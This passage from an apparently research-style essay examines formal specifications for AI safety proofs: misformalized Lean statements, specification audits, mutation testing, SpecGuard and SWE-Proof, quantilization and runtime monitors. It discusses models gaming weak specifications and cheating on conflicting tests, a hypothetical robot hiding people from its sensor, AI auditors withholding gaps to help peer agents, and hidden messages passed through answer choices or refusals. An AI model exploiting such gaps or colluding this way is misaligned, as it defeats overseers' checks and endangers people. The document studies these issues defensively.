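There may still be warning signs, such as the sudden shortness of the answers, which helped make Tan's results look suspicious. But a short program can be correct. In the episode with the impossible method, the model also had to write a method that returns the square of *n*. It correctly wrote a single line that multiplies *n* by itself, and that line looks much like the farm program.

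The 93.5% therefore measures how often the model satisfied the specifications, but we don't know how often the specifications were good. Tan's filter kept only 294 of the 443 tasks from DafnyBench, which hints that some were not. We can't apply that proportion here, because the two studies prepared their tasks differently and the filter also removed easy tasks. Still, some of the verified programs may well do less than intended. The model isn't always to blame, because the specification was the only official statement of the program's purpose in these tasks, whereas Tan's model also had a description in English.

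### A wrong statement in mathematics

Mathematicians who use AI to prove theorems have the same problem. They call a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one a *misformalization*.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind, and documents a case involving a problem of Paul Erdős about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The problem is whether some graph with ℵ₂ points has chromatic number ℵ₂ even though every part of it with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀.

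AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses reinforcement learning to prove statements in Lean, found a trivial solution to a draft formalization that used "equal to ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀". One of the original papers includes "at most" and another omits it.

The change makes the problem easy. Suppose there were such a graph, and take any part of it with ℵ₁ points. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough for this part. Since ℵ₁ points share only ℵ₀ colours, some colour belongs to ℵ₁ of them. No two of those points are joined, so they form a part with ℵ₁ points and chromatic number 1. But the draft requires every such part to have chromatic number ℵ₀, so no such graph exists. With "at most", a chromatic number of 1 is allowed and this argument fails.

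AlphaProof did nothing wrong here, since it settled the statement it was given. The project's maintainers regularly run such systems on their statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations.

Flawed statements can account for most of a prover's successes when the intended problems are very hard. Suppose that 2 of 100 statements have a trivial flaw that the prover always finds, and that it can solve 1% of the other 98. It will then succeed on about three statements, two of them because of flaws. If the other 98 were harder, flaws would account for an even larger share of its successes.

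Most misformalizations aren't useful loopholes, though. The maintainers have corrected 291, and in an audit of 100 sampled statements they found 14 that were unfaithful. Only 3 of these were weaker than intended, and at most 2 had a trivial shortcut. Another 4 couldn't be proved at all, and the other 7 differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove.

The error can also be in the original problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, proved a Lean version of another Erdős problem, number 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The more serious error was in Erdős's own version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s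 AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. So Aristotle had solved a weaker version of the problem, and nobody had noticed until then that it was weaker.

Boris Alexeev, who had applied Aristotle to the problem, later called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. He said this in a discussion about when to trust a Lean proof, which Rute (2025) had started in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on Erdős problems, uses a program to check proofs, but a mathematician reviewed the new formal statements for 17 problems that had none in the Google DeepMind collection.

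### Writing a proof and living under one

The task for all of these systems was to pass the verifier, so Tan's model gained from any weakness in the specification that made a program easier to verify. A safety proof usually restricts a system that has some other task, and many weaknesses in the proof's specification won't help with that task.

The models also had many attempts. Tan estimates that the first run called the verifier about 200,000 times. With that many attempts, training could find the constant 0 without the model understanding the specification. A robot working in a warehouse would get far fewer attempts.

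The specifications that the models read described programs they were about to write. None of the models had a finished proof about its own behaviour, or about a checker between it and the world. The model that went over the forbidden list came closest, but it was reading about how its work would be checked, and it never tried its idea.

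## Can a specification be tested for gaps before a system relies on it?

The specification for Tan's packing task was so weak that the constant 0 satisfied it, and somebody could have discovered this before training a model on it. A *specification audit* is a search for wrong behaviour that a specification accepts (members of *S* outside *I*) or right behaviour that it rejects (members of *I* outside *S*). One clear example proves that the specification has a fault, but finding none proves much less, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places.

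### Checks that a program can run

Some specifications are so defective that every program satisfies them. A verifier proves that if the preconditions hold when a program starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. If the preconditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring both *n* > 5 and *n* < 3, no input meets them and every program passes. An auditor can test for this by taking a correct program and inserting the assertion "false" just before it returns. The verifier should reject the result, since no run can make "false" true. If it accepts, it has concluded that no run reaches the assertion, and its approval is no evidence that a program is correct. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) includes this test with every specification in a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects.

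For the warehouse rule, G(*d* → *v* ≤ 0.25), the equivalent check looks for a permitted run in which *d* is true. Many such runs exist because people walk up to the robot, so the rule passes, even though the robot can later keep *d* false by stacking pallets. The check catches rules that are vacuous whatever the system does, but not rules that a system can make vacuous.

A specification should also reject programs that people already know to be wrong. Every bug report supplies one, the program before its repair. Ma, Mikek and colleagues modeled 1,709 unrepaired programs, and the verifier rejected all of them under the specifications that the repaired versions satisfy.

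A specification can be tested with wrong outputs, which are easier to produce than wrong programs. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong answers for given inputs, such as answers that are off by one. The specification's completeness score is the share of these answers it rejects. One of the paper's examples is a program that should return the largest number in a list. A weak specification for it has the precondition that the list contains more than one number, and requires only that the result is at least 0. Suppose an auditor tests the list 3, 7 with the wrong answers 6, 8, 3, 0 and −1. The specification rejects only −1, so it scores 20%. If the list contains a single number, the precondition fails and the specification rejects nothing.

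The auditor has to confirm that the specification accepts right answers as well as rejects wrong ones. A postcondition that nothing can satisfy would score high for rejecting every wrong answer, but it would also reject every right one.

*Mutation testing* makes small changes to a correct program, one at a time, to produce wrong programs, and runs the verifier on each. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) illustrates this with a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. The postcondition requires everything in the result to be in both lists. If the tool deletes the step that adds elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list but still verifies. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" repairs the specification by requiring every common element to appear in the result.

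Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs and examined 284 of the surviving variants by hand. They found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A surviving variant can be harmless, since some changes don't affect what a program does. A rejection can also be misleading, since the verifier may reject a variant only because the loop invariants written for the original program no longer fit it.

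Ma, Mikek and colleagues generated 25,457 variants. The verifier rejected 25,163 of them, accepted 211, and gave no clear verdict on the rest. The researchers require each specification to reject only 80% of its variants, because a specification that rejected every harmless change would permit only one way of writing the answer.

Mutation mostly produces mistakes that a careless programmer might make. Changing a single operator in the controller is unlikely to make it hide people behind pallets, because that is a different plan from working carefully.

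### Wrong programs written on purpose

An adversary can test a specification for gaps. It gets the specification and the verifier, and has to write a program that passes verification but that anyone who had read the task would call wrong.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues reproduce twenty such attacks on a single specification. Django, a framework for building websites, normally clears an object's identifier in memory after deleting the object from the database. A fast route for simple deletions skipped this step, and the official fix adds one line. The specification requires the identifier to be gone after a successful deletion. The program must also report the number of deleted rows that the database returned, and it may issue only one deletion command.

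An earlier version of this specification accepted two wrong programs. Both read tallies that the formal model of the database happened to expose. One used a tally to decide whether to restore the identifier, and the other reported a tally in place of the deletion's own result. With a real database, reading either tally would require an extra query, which the fast route must avoid. The team rewrote the specification so that the program has no permission to read any of the database's records. This is a better response to the nearest unblocked strategy than adding a clause to rule out each wrong program, because it removes a whole family of strategies.

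Of the twenty attacks on the rewritten specification, eighteen failed, one could not run because the verifier's translator rejected it, and one passed. The program that passed clears the identifier before the database deletes the object, and restores the identifier if the deletion fails. The team confirmed that this is a correct alternative by turning it into a real patch and running the project's hidden tests. However, the same paper shows that hidden tests miss many errors, so a wrong program that passed both the specification and the tests would be counted as correct.

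### Two formal versions of one text

Two people or models can formalise the same text independently, and a verifier can then check whether the results are equivalent. When they aren't, the verifier can often supply a case on which they differ. Suppose one engineer writes the warehouse rule for *detected* people and another writes it for all people. The two rules give different answers for a person hidden behind a stack of pallets, so the designers could learn of the gap before the robot finds it.

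*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tests for gaps by comparing two models' readings of 96 clinical trial descriptions. One model turned the numerical conditions for taking part into a Dafny formula. A second model wrote a program from the same text, and Dafny checked whether the formula and program agreed on every possible patient. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they agreed for 59.3% of the documents. With the strongest pair in the study, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, they agreed for only 34.4%. That pair set incompatible thresholds for the same quantity in 42.7% of the documents.

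Two careful readers would probably disagree less often than these numbers suggest. The first model had instructions to preserve the exact wording and the second had instructions to infer what the clinicians meant, so some of the disagreement came from those instructions.

The comparison is informative only if the two versions are independent. In a first attempt, Maji gave both models the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 results at once, but the shared list had left the models nothing to interpret differently. In the later experiment, a weak model passed one case by calling the other model's formula instead of writing its own logic. Dafny accepted this because it was comparing the formula with itself.

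Two people who read a specification independently can still make the same mistake. Suppose each misreads 10% of rules. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same rule 1% of the time. If half the mistakes come from wording that misleads everybody, both misread at least 5% of rules, and comparing their readings won't reveal the problem in those cases because they agree.

### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

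Biyani and Dvijotham apply the same idea to coding tasks whose tests contradict the description, the kind on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. Their tool, SpecGuard, proceeds in three steps:

- One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can run as a program.
- A second agent translates the tests into Lean.
- A third agent writes a connector, which feeds each tested input to the specification and compares the output with what the test demands.

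The first agent must not see the tests, because a specification based on a faulty test would repeat the fault. If the outputs differ, Lean can certify that

¬∃ *f*: Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*),

meaning that no program *f* satisfies both the formal description and the formal tests. In one task, Django should print years with four digits, so year 1 becomes "0001", but an altered test demands "001". The specification produces "0001" for that input, and so must any program that agrees with it, which means that every such program fails the test. Lean settles this by computing the output, without any search for a proof.

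Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 repair tasks and compared SpecGuard with a judge that takes a majority vote over five verdicts from the same model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Wrongly reports no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reaches no conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| Reports a conflict in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

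SpecGuard's miss rate is 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for the judge, because SpecGuard often returns no verdict. The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. The lack of a verdict can still be useful, since a company that held back every task with a reported conflict or no clear verdict would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, along with about 24% of the sound ones.

Other models did better at detection. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, 72.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of Lean certificates, 51.1%. Detections without a certificate come from running the specification and have no completed proof.

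A certificate proves that two translations conflict, but either translation can be wrong. An expert inspected 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. One proof never used the test's requirements. Its connector just returned "fail", so the theorem would have held for any test, although the conflict in that task was real. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and found that 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking.

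SpecGuard was also tested on 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public Python projects. It found nine and certified eight of those nine, wrongly cleared one, and reached no conclusion on the other twelve.

SpecGuard looks for the extreme case in which *S* ∩ *I* is empty. It would not have flagged Tan's packing task, because a correct packing program satisfies both the description and *result* ≥ 0, so the two don't conflict. To find a weak specification φ, an auditor has to prove something else:

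∃ *f*: φ(*f*) ∧ ¬ψ(*f*),

where ψ is a second formal version of what the task requires. In the packing task, the program that always returns 0 is such an *f*. The difficult part is writing ψ.

### All the checks at once

SWE-Proof combines most of these methods. Its 500 tasks come from an existing collection of reported bugs, each with a known correct repair. AI agents wrote a specification for each task while able to see the official repair. The verifiers can't process ordinary Python, so the agents also wrote a model of the repair in a language that a verifier accepts. Every task then had to pass a series of checks and was sent back for revision if it failed any of them.

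| Gate | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Verification | The model of the repair satisfies the specification |
| Discrimination | The model of the unrepaired program fails |
| Mutation | At least 80% of small variants fail |
| Hygiene | The files contain no unfinished proofs or other ways around the verifier |
| Resolution | The official repair passes the project's hidden tests |
| Axiom soundness | Assumptions about unchanged functions hold when auditors run those functions |
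| Conformance | The model and the real code agree on a large set of generated inputs, usually at least 100,000 |
| Soundness and completeness | Auditors find no correct behaviour that the specification rejects and no wrong program that it accepts |
| Property-based falsification | Programs that auditors have labelled correct or wrong get the matching verdict |
| Equivalence | Every difference between the model and the official repair preserves behaviour |
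| Leakage | The specification does not give the repair away |

The auditors are language models, but in most cases a program decides whether an attack has worked. For example, if an auditor submits a wrong program, it counts against the specification only if the verifier accepts it.

All 500 tasks eventually passed, but this is little evidence of how good the auditors are, because the agents revised each specification until the attacks stopped working. Ma, Mikek and colleagues got a better measure by running a similar audit on specifications that had not gone through this process. The auditors rejected between a third and two thirds of them.

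The team then had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the 500 repairs. Without help, it passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An auditor searched the passing patches for inputs that they handle wrongly and the official repair handles correctly. The audit ruled out 134 of the 425 patches, or nearly a third, which lowered the success rate to 58.2%. Ma, Mikek and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the passing patches, but the drop of 26.8 percentage points is a share of all 500 tasks.

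The paper is also inconsistent about this audit, which is included in the main results even though, according to one appendix, nobody had run it. A similar audit in a different setting found confirmed errors in 122 of 421 passing patches (29%), so the true figure is probably close to that.

When the team supplied a correct specification, the model's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to 95.1%, averaged over three verification systems. Telling the model only which functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%. The other 6.9 points seem to be due to the specification, although in repeated runs with one of the verifiers, its contribution was closer to 4. The benefit disappeared on a second set of larger tasks, where the model succeeded on 61.2% without help and on 55.8% to 59.9% with a specification.

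### When models write the specification

New software has no official repair from which to copy a correct specification. When Opus 4.8 was asked to write its own specification and verify its work against that specification, its success rate on the hidden tests stayed at about 85%.

In a separate experiment, the model received only the bug report and the code. It had to write a specification, together with a program that satisfies it, and no patch. Three auditors checked five properties:

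- The assumptions about existing functions are true.
- The preconditions exclude no legitimate input.
- Correct behaviour satisfies the specification.
- No buggy version of the functions it covers satisfies it.
- It covers all the behaviour that the task requires, which the paper calls faithfulness.

On average, 56% of the specifications passed, with pass rates from 46.0% to 61.4% depending on the verifier. Faithfulness was the main problem and failed in 42.5% of cases. The model usually described part of the task correctly and left the rest unspecified.

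In one example, Django's date form crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The official fix returns "0-0-0" for such a year but returns ordinary impossible dates with their own digits. Opus 4.8 wrote a patch that returned the digits in both cases. The patch's specification had only two outcomes, a valid date and a fallback, so both the official fix and the faulty patch satisfied it. The patch therefore failed the hidden tests even though its proof was correct.

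In another run, the model again wrote a specification that merged the two kinds of invalid date, and all three auditors rejected it as unfaithful. However, the auditors could compare it with the official repair. A reader with only a crash report might not have known that the developers wanted "0-0-0".

Ma, Mikek and colleagues report two more failure rates, 92% and 51%, which belong to a different setting. There, the model wrote a patch as well as a specification. Of the specifications that accompanied failed patches, 92% failed the audit, compared with 51% of those that accompanied successful ones. About 85% of the patches succeeded, so the overall failure rate was roughly

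0.85 × 51% + 0.15 × 92% ≈ 57%.

In the setting without a patch, the figure was 44%. The two figures can't be parts of one total. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since the model that also wrote a patch was told that its specification didn't have to be exhaustive.

The audit's verdicts help predict whether a patch will fail. With one of the verifiers, patches failed 22.3% of the time when the accompanying specification failed the audit and 2.1% of the time when it passed, even though the auditors saw neither the patch nor its test results. But many successful patches came with poor specifications, so a model can evidently write a successful patch without being able to state formally what the patch should do.

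### Intent that nobody has written down

No proof can connect a formal statement to an intent that nobody has written down. Designers can write a second formula ψ that seems closer to what they want and prove that the specification implies it, but they then have to ask whether ψ is what they want. At some point a person has to read a formula, or look at examples of what it permits, and judge whether it matches the intent.

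Sometimes the people involved have different intentions. A function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, returned a threshold above 1 for scores that were probabilities. The person who reported the bug suggested capping it at 1. The maintainers decided that this value wasn't a real threshold and changed it to infinity. A specification based on the report would permit the cap, but the hidden tests accept only infinity. SWE-Proof follows the maintainers, which is reasonable, but no verifier could have determined whose intention to follow.

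Existing audits also depend heavily on having an answer to compare with. SWE-Proof had the official repair, and Biyani and Dvijotham treat the task description as authoritative. The designers of the warehouse robot could write down a few examples of careful work and a few dangerous plans. Nobody has a correct program to mutate for a rule such as "never give harmful advice".

Some intentions also don't fit the form of the specification. The team applied its method to 266 larger tasks, and every verifier failed on 22 of them because the repair changed something other than functions' return values, for instance by moving or renaming code.

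### An auditor weaker than the system

An audit can find only the gaps that the auditor thinks of or that its search reaches. Let *A* be the set of behaviours the auditor discovers, and *F* the set the system can discover. After the designers repair every gap the audit reports, the system can still exploit any behaviour in the gap that is in *F* but not in *A*. If the system is more capable than the auditor, *F* may contain plans that never occurred to anyone. Because the auditor misses these plans, the audit comes back clean even though the system can still exploit them.

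The auditor also has to find every gap that matters, because the system needs only one. If a specification has 20 gaps and an audit has an independent 0.9 probability of finding each, the probability that it finds them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Three audits whose misses are independent of each other would together raise this to 98%. Three audits by copies of one model may improve very little on a single audit, because Philipp's caution about reviewers that share a model applies to them too.

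The standard reply is that AI auditors improve too. Designers can use a copy of the system as the auditor, and it should be able to find any gap the system can, given the same information and effort. It can try thousands of attacks without harming anyone. Its reports are easier to check than to produce, since a program can confirm that a plan satisfies the specification and a person can often see at once that the plan is dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus* called in 2025 for research on methods to discover loopholes, and the attacks on the Django specification show that such methods can already find real ones.

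An auditor can also use the system's score to look for gaps. The designers of the warehouse robot could search a simulation for permitted plans that exceed the 60 parcels an hour achieved by careful work, and inspect each one. They wouldn't have to think of pallets beforehand, but the simulation would have to represent how pallets affect the sensor, and a person would have to recognise the harm. If a plan is long and technical, the designers may not understand what is wrong with it even after the auditor finds it.

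The reply depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the auditor works as hard as the system will. An audit might last a week, whereas the system may operate for years and meet situations that nobody simulated. The second is that a copy of the system will report what it finds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tended to help their peers, and an auditor with similar tendencies might keep quiet about a gap that other copies could use. Ma, Mikek and colleagues measured how often their auditors agreed with one another, which would not reveal a gap that all of them withheld. Designers could plant gaps in a specification and count how many an auditor reports, though this tests it only on gaps the designers could think of.

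An audit also goes out of date when an upgrade enlarges *F*. Repeating the old checks takes little computing time. For SWE-Proof and its extension to larger tasks, verifying every specification again takes 8.4 hours, and running all 23,482 stored test programs takes 87 hours. But the stored programs contain only attacks that earlier auditors thought of, so each upgrade also requires a new search by an auditor at least as capable as the new system.

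## Can a system be built so that the remaining gaps do less harm?

No audit is certain to find every gap, so designers also need ways to limit the damage from the gaps that remain. They can give the system fewer options, make it search those options less thoroughly, or change what it tries to achieve. These remedies work even if no one knows where the gaps are, but most of them reduce performance, and a system that has read its proof can get around some of them much more easily than others.

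### Leaving less to choose

Some supporters of safety proofs have proposed that a system should supply two proofs with each answer, one that the answer meets the specification and one that no other answer does. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. Without the second proof, a system with 1,024 acceptable answers could choose any of them, which gives it control of 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). It could use those bits to pass a hidden message to another system, or to choose the most harmful answer that the specification allows.

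Only one output can meet the search routine's three postconditions for a given list. Suppose that two positions *i* < *j* both met them. Since *i* is less than *n*, the second postcondition gives *a*[*i*] = *x*, but the third, applied to *j*, gives *a*[*i*] ≠ *x*, a contradiction. However, endlessly many programs that compute this position would pass, including the version that counts to a trillion first. People therefore leave a system no choice of answer if they ask it for the position instead of the program.

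Most practical tasks are more like writing the program. If the warehouse robot may move 20 parcels in any order, it has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ acceptable plans, or about 61 bits of choice. Designers could add a tie-breaking rule, such as "use the acceptable order that comes first alphabetically", but the system would then have to prove that every earlier order is unacceptable, which may be far harder than finding an acceptable one. One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if AI could do only tasks with provably unique answers. A weaker version of the proposal only limits the number of bits. For example, a proof that at most 16 answers are acceptable would leave about 4 bits.

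A specification that permits only one answer prevents the system from choosing among wrong answers, but that one answer can still be wrong. The specification in Tan's farm task permits exactly one number, and if its formula were mistaken, that number would be wrong too.

Reading its safety proof doesn't help a system much when only one answer is acceptable. The system could still look for choices the theorem doesn't account for, such as the spacing of the text, the time it takes to answer, or which of many valid proofs it submits. Designers can put every answer into a standard format, release it at a fixed time and discard the submitted proof after checking it. They can't remove the option to decline, and over 1,000 questions a pattern of refusals could carry up to 1,000 bits.

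### Erring on the side of caution

When a task has many good answers, designers can forbid more than they need to. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a specification can just list states that the system must avoid, without describing what people value.

In the warehouse, a conservative rule would forbid fast movement unless the sensor shows that the whole area within 2 metres is empty. Any spot the sensor can't see would count as occupied. Stacking pallets would then slow the robot down, because it hides more of the floor. The designers' first repair had the same effect. The world model can be conservative in the same way. It doesn't need to predict where each person will walk if the proof covers every path a person could take at up to 2 metres a second. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as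 a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each one.

This approach blocks some useful behaviour. A DNA synthesiser that refused every sequence for a protein that might help a virus to enter human cells would also refuse some helpful gene therapies. A stricter rule also makes the remaining gaps more attractive by comparison, as the arm's speed limit did when it ruled out safe work at 0.4 metres a second. Sometimes the cautious model is too broad to be useful. Someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot might do almost anything afterwards, and under a model that allows for anything, nearly every reply would count as unsafe. Critics doubt that anybody can write a useful cautious model of human psychology. Supporters mostly concede this for chatbots, and recommend the approach for things like power grids and supply chains.

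Designers can also put a time limit on a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the world model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof has at least a 95% chance of holding in reality over 50 steps, compared with 37% over 1,000. But over twenty periods of 50 steps, the chance falls back to 37%, so a shorter limit helps only if people correct the model between periods. A proof with a time limit also doesn't cover delayed harm, such as a stack of pallets that falls over after the limit has passed.

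The specification therefore has to cover the state the system leaves behind. One design does this with two controllers, an advanced one that nobody fully understands and a simple backup that people can verify. Before each move, a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if the advanced controller carried on for two more steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over while it can still do so. The 3-metre threshold in the warehouse works similarly, because the arm may move fast only while it could still brake in time. Switching the system off is often not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't lose its controller mid-journey.

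They also want a monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions and hands control to the backup when the two diverge. One critic liked the idea but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee is relative to the world model, which the monitor checks. If somebody stepped out from behind the pallets, the monitor would detect the jump in the distance reading.

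A runtime monitor with a backup controller does much less about specification gaps. As long as people stay hidden from the sensor, its readings match an accurate model's predictions, and the monitor has nothing to detect. A system that has read the proof can choose plans that keep those people hidden. The backup also needs its own definition of safety. If "safe" just means "stationary", the backup can stop the robot in front of a vehicle, which is the weakness Mitsch and colleagues found in passive safety.

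### Searching less hard

The selection condition assumes that the system picks the highest-scoring behaviour it can find. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes catastrophe unless the description of its goal contains an astronomical amount of information. In the same model, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo by pursuing a flawed goal. A designer might therefore try to limit the system's search for high-scoring behaviour instead of trying to specify its goal perfectly.

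*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, is a precise way of doing this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where she worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Because it discards everything else, it scales up the probabilities of what remains by 1/*q*. A plan with probability *e* in the original distribution therefore has a probability of at most

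*e*/*q*.

Suppose that human operators hide people behind pallets in one shift out of 1,000. A robot that picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth of their shifts will hide people with probability at most 0.001/0.1 = 1%, whereas a robot that maximises the score would hide them every time if that scored highest.

The robot can't beat this bound by understanding the proof. A better understanding may change how the robot ranks the plans, but not how often they occur in the distribution, and the bound holds for any ranking. Quantilization is therefore unusually well suited to a system that can read its own specification, provided the system actually samples this way.

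Combining it with a proven rule weakens the bound. If a share *s* of the operators' shifts satisfies the specification, and the robot samples only from those, the bound becomes *e*/(*qs*), which is 2% when *s* is 50% and 20% when *s* is 5%.

The main assumption is that the original distribution is trustworthy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a condition on the distribution's average harm. If the harm left out of the score averages *k* under the original distribution, it averages at most *k*/*q* under quantilization. Harm equivalent to half a parcel an hour could grow to 5 parcels an hour with *q* = 0.1, or to 50 with *q* = 0.01. The theorem also assumes a limit on how beneficial the unmeasured effects can be. Without this limit, quantilization guarantees nothing, and plain imitation has the best guarantee.

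Repeated choices increase the risk. With a 1% chance per shift, about ten of 1,000 shifts would have hidden people. The risk is greater if the robot quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If a plan has five steps and operators would take each step one time in ten, they would carry out the whole plan one time in 100,000. Quantilizing whole plans with *q* = 0.1 raises this to at most one in 10,000. Quantilizing each step can raise the probability of every step from one tenth to 1, so the robot may carry out the plan every time. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

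Choosing the best of ten random plans takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a 0.1-quantilizer does roughly as well as an optimiser with that much choice. The choice is much less dangerous if the plans come from the records of careful workers than if they come from the space of all possible strategies. One critic assumed the second case when he concluded that quantilization is effectively just a limit on output, and he dismissed it because MIRI had already found such limits unsatisfactory.

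Developers of language models already use a close relative called *best-of-n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer with probability *e* wins with probability at most *ne*, so the best of ten has the same 1% bound as before. Suppose that the robot's plans have scores spread evenly between 40 and 60 parcels, except that one in 1,000 hides people and scores 95. If the designers consider such a plan as bad as losing 1,000 parcels an hour, the true value of picking the best of *n* is on average

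0.999ⁿ × (40 + 20*n*/(*n* + 1)) − 1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

With more selection, this improves from about 49 for one plan to 52 for three, then worsens to 48 for ten and −41 for a hundred.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point as selection for high scores gets stronger. Their tuning method is designed to find that point, and in their experiments it outperformed ordinary best-of-*n*. However, it needs examples labelled with true quality as well as scores, so somebody has to recognise the harm in those examples.

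Carey tested quantilization on three simple games with misleading scores, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human plays of each. In one game, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. Quantilizers beat systems trained to maximise the misleading score in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot game, and only with *q* = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

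### A trustworthy distribution is hard to find

Nobody has complete records of how careful people would act in every situation, so in practice the distribution would come from a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator must be uncertain about what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it assigns some probability to things they would never do. If careful operators would hide people one time in a million but the imitator puts the probability at one in 1,000, the bound with *q* = 0.1 rises from 0.001% to 1%.

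Their paper is about a common training method that rewards a language model while penalising it for straying from a base model that imitates people. They prove that an agent can score almost as high as possible while staying close to an ideal imitator, if it waits for something unprecedented to happen. This works because the imitator assigns some probability to people behaving normally until that moment and then starting to maximise the score. How far the agent must stray depends on how many bits it takes to describe the score and the event. More training data barely increases that distance, because simple new events keep occurring.

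A 0.1-quantilizer that picks one whole plan strays from its base model by only 3.3 bits, which is probably too little to exploit that model's reluctance to rule out simple behaviour. One that makes 1,000 separate choices can stray by about 3,300 bits. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an open language model learned to exploit this reluctance during training, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

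Scoring programs are often accurate for typical answers and wrong about rare ones, a weakness that two papers address. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers before picking the best. This would discourage strange exploits, but also good ideas that are unusual. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines how to correct a flawed score with a limited number of expert judgements. In its tests on clinical notes and on flattery, having experts grade the model's typical answers left the reward hacking in place, whereas having them grade answers chosen by a different sampling rule reduced it. Designers who correct a warehouse score by reviewing ordinary shifts would have the same problem, because pallets hide people in very few of those shifts.

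*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, expects that simply limiting optimisation would significantly reduce performance, and doesn't consider the trade-off worthwhile. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead the system optimises. The method in *MONA* (2025) does this by training an agent to choose each step for the immediate approval it earns from an overseer, who considers the longer term. An agent trained this way has no reason to build a strange stack of pallets for a later benefit unless the overseer also sees some point in it. The method doesn't help against a gap that takes only one step to exploit.

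### Reading the specification as evidence

A system can also treat its specification as a clue to what the designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea for rewards. They assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, and that it may be misleading anywhere else. If *r* is the stated reward and *r*\* the true one, then by Bayes' rule

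P(*r*\* | *r*) ∝ P(*r* | *r*\*) × P(*r*\*).

The middle term is high when pursuing *r* in the designers' original setting also scores well under *r*\*. The system ends up with a range of possible true rewards and avoids actions that would be terrible under some of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward or comparing each outcome with a familiar baseline.

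The same reasoning applies to the warehouse rule. The designers may care only about detected people, or they may care about everyone. If they did not have tall stacks of pallets in mind, they would have written the same rule with either intention, so the rule is no evidence either way. Hiding people is worth 95 parcels under the first interpretation and −1,000 under the second, while careful work is worth 60 under both. A robot that maximised the average would work carefully if it gave the second interpretation a probability above 35/1,095, or about 3.2%.

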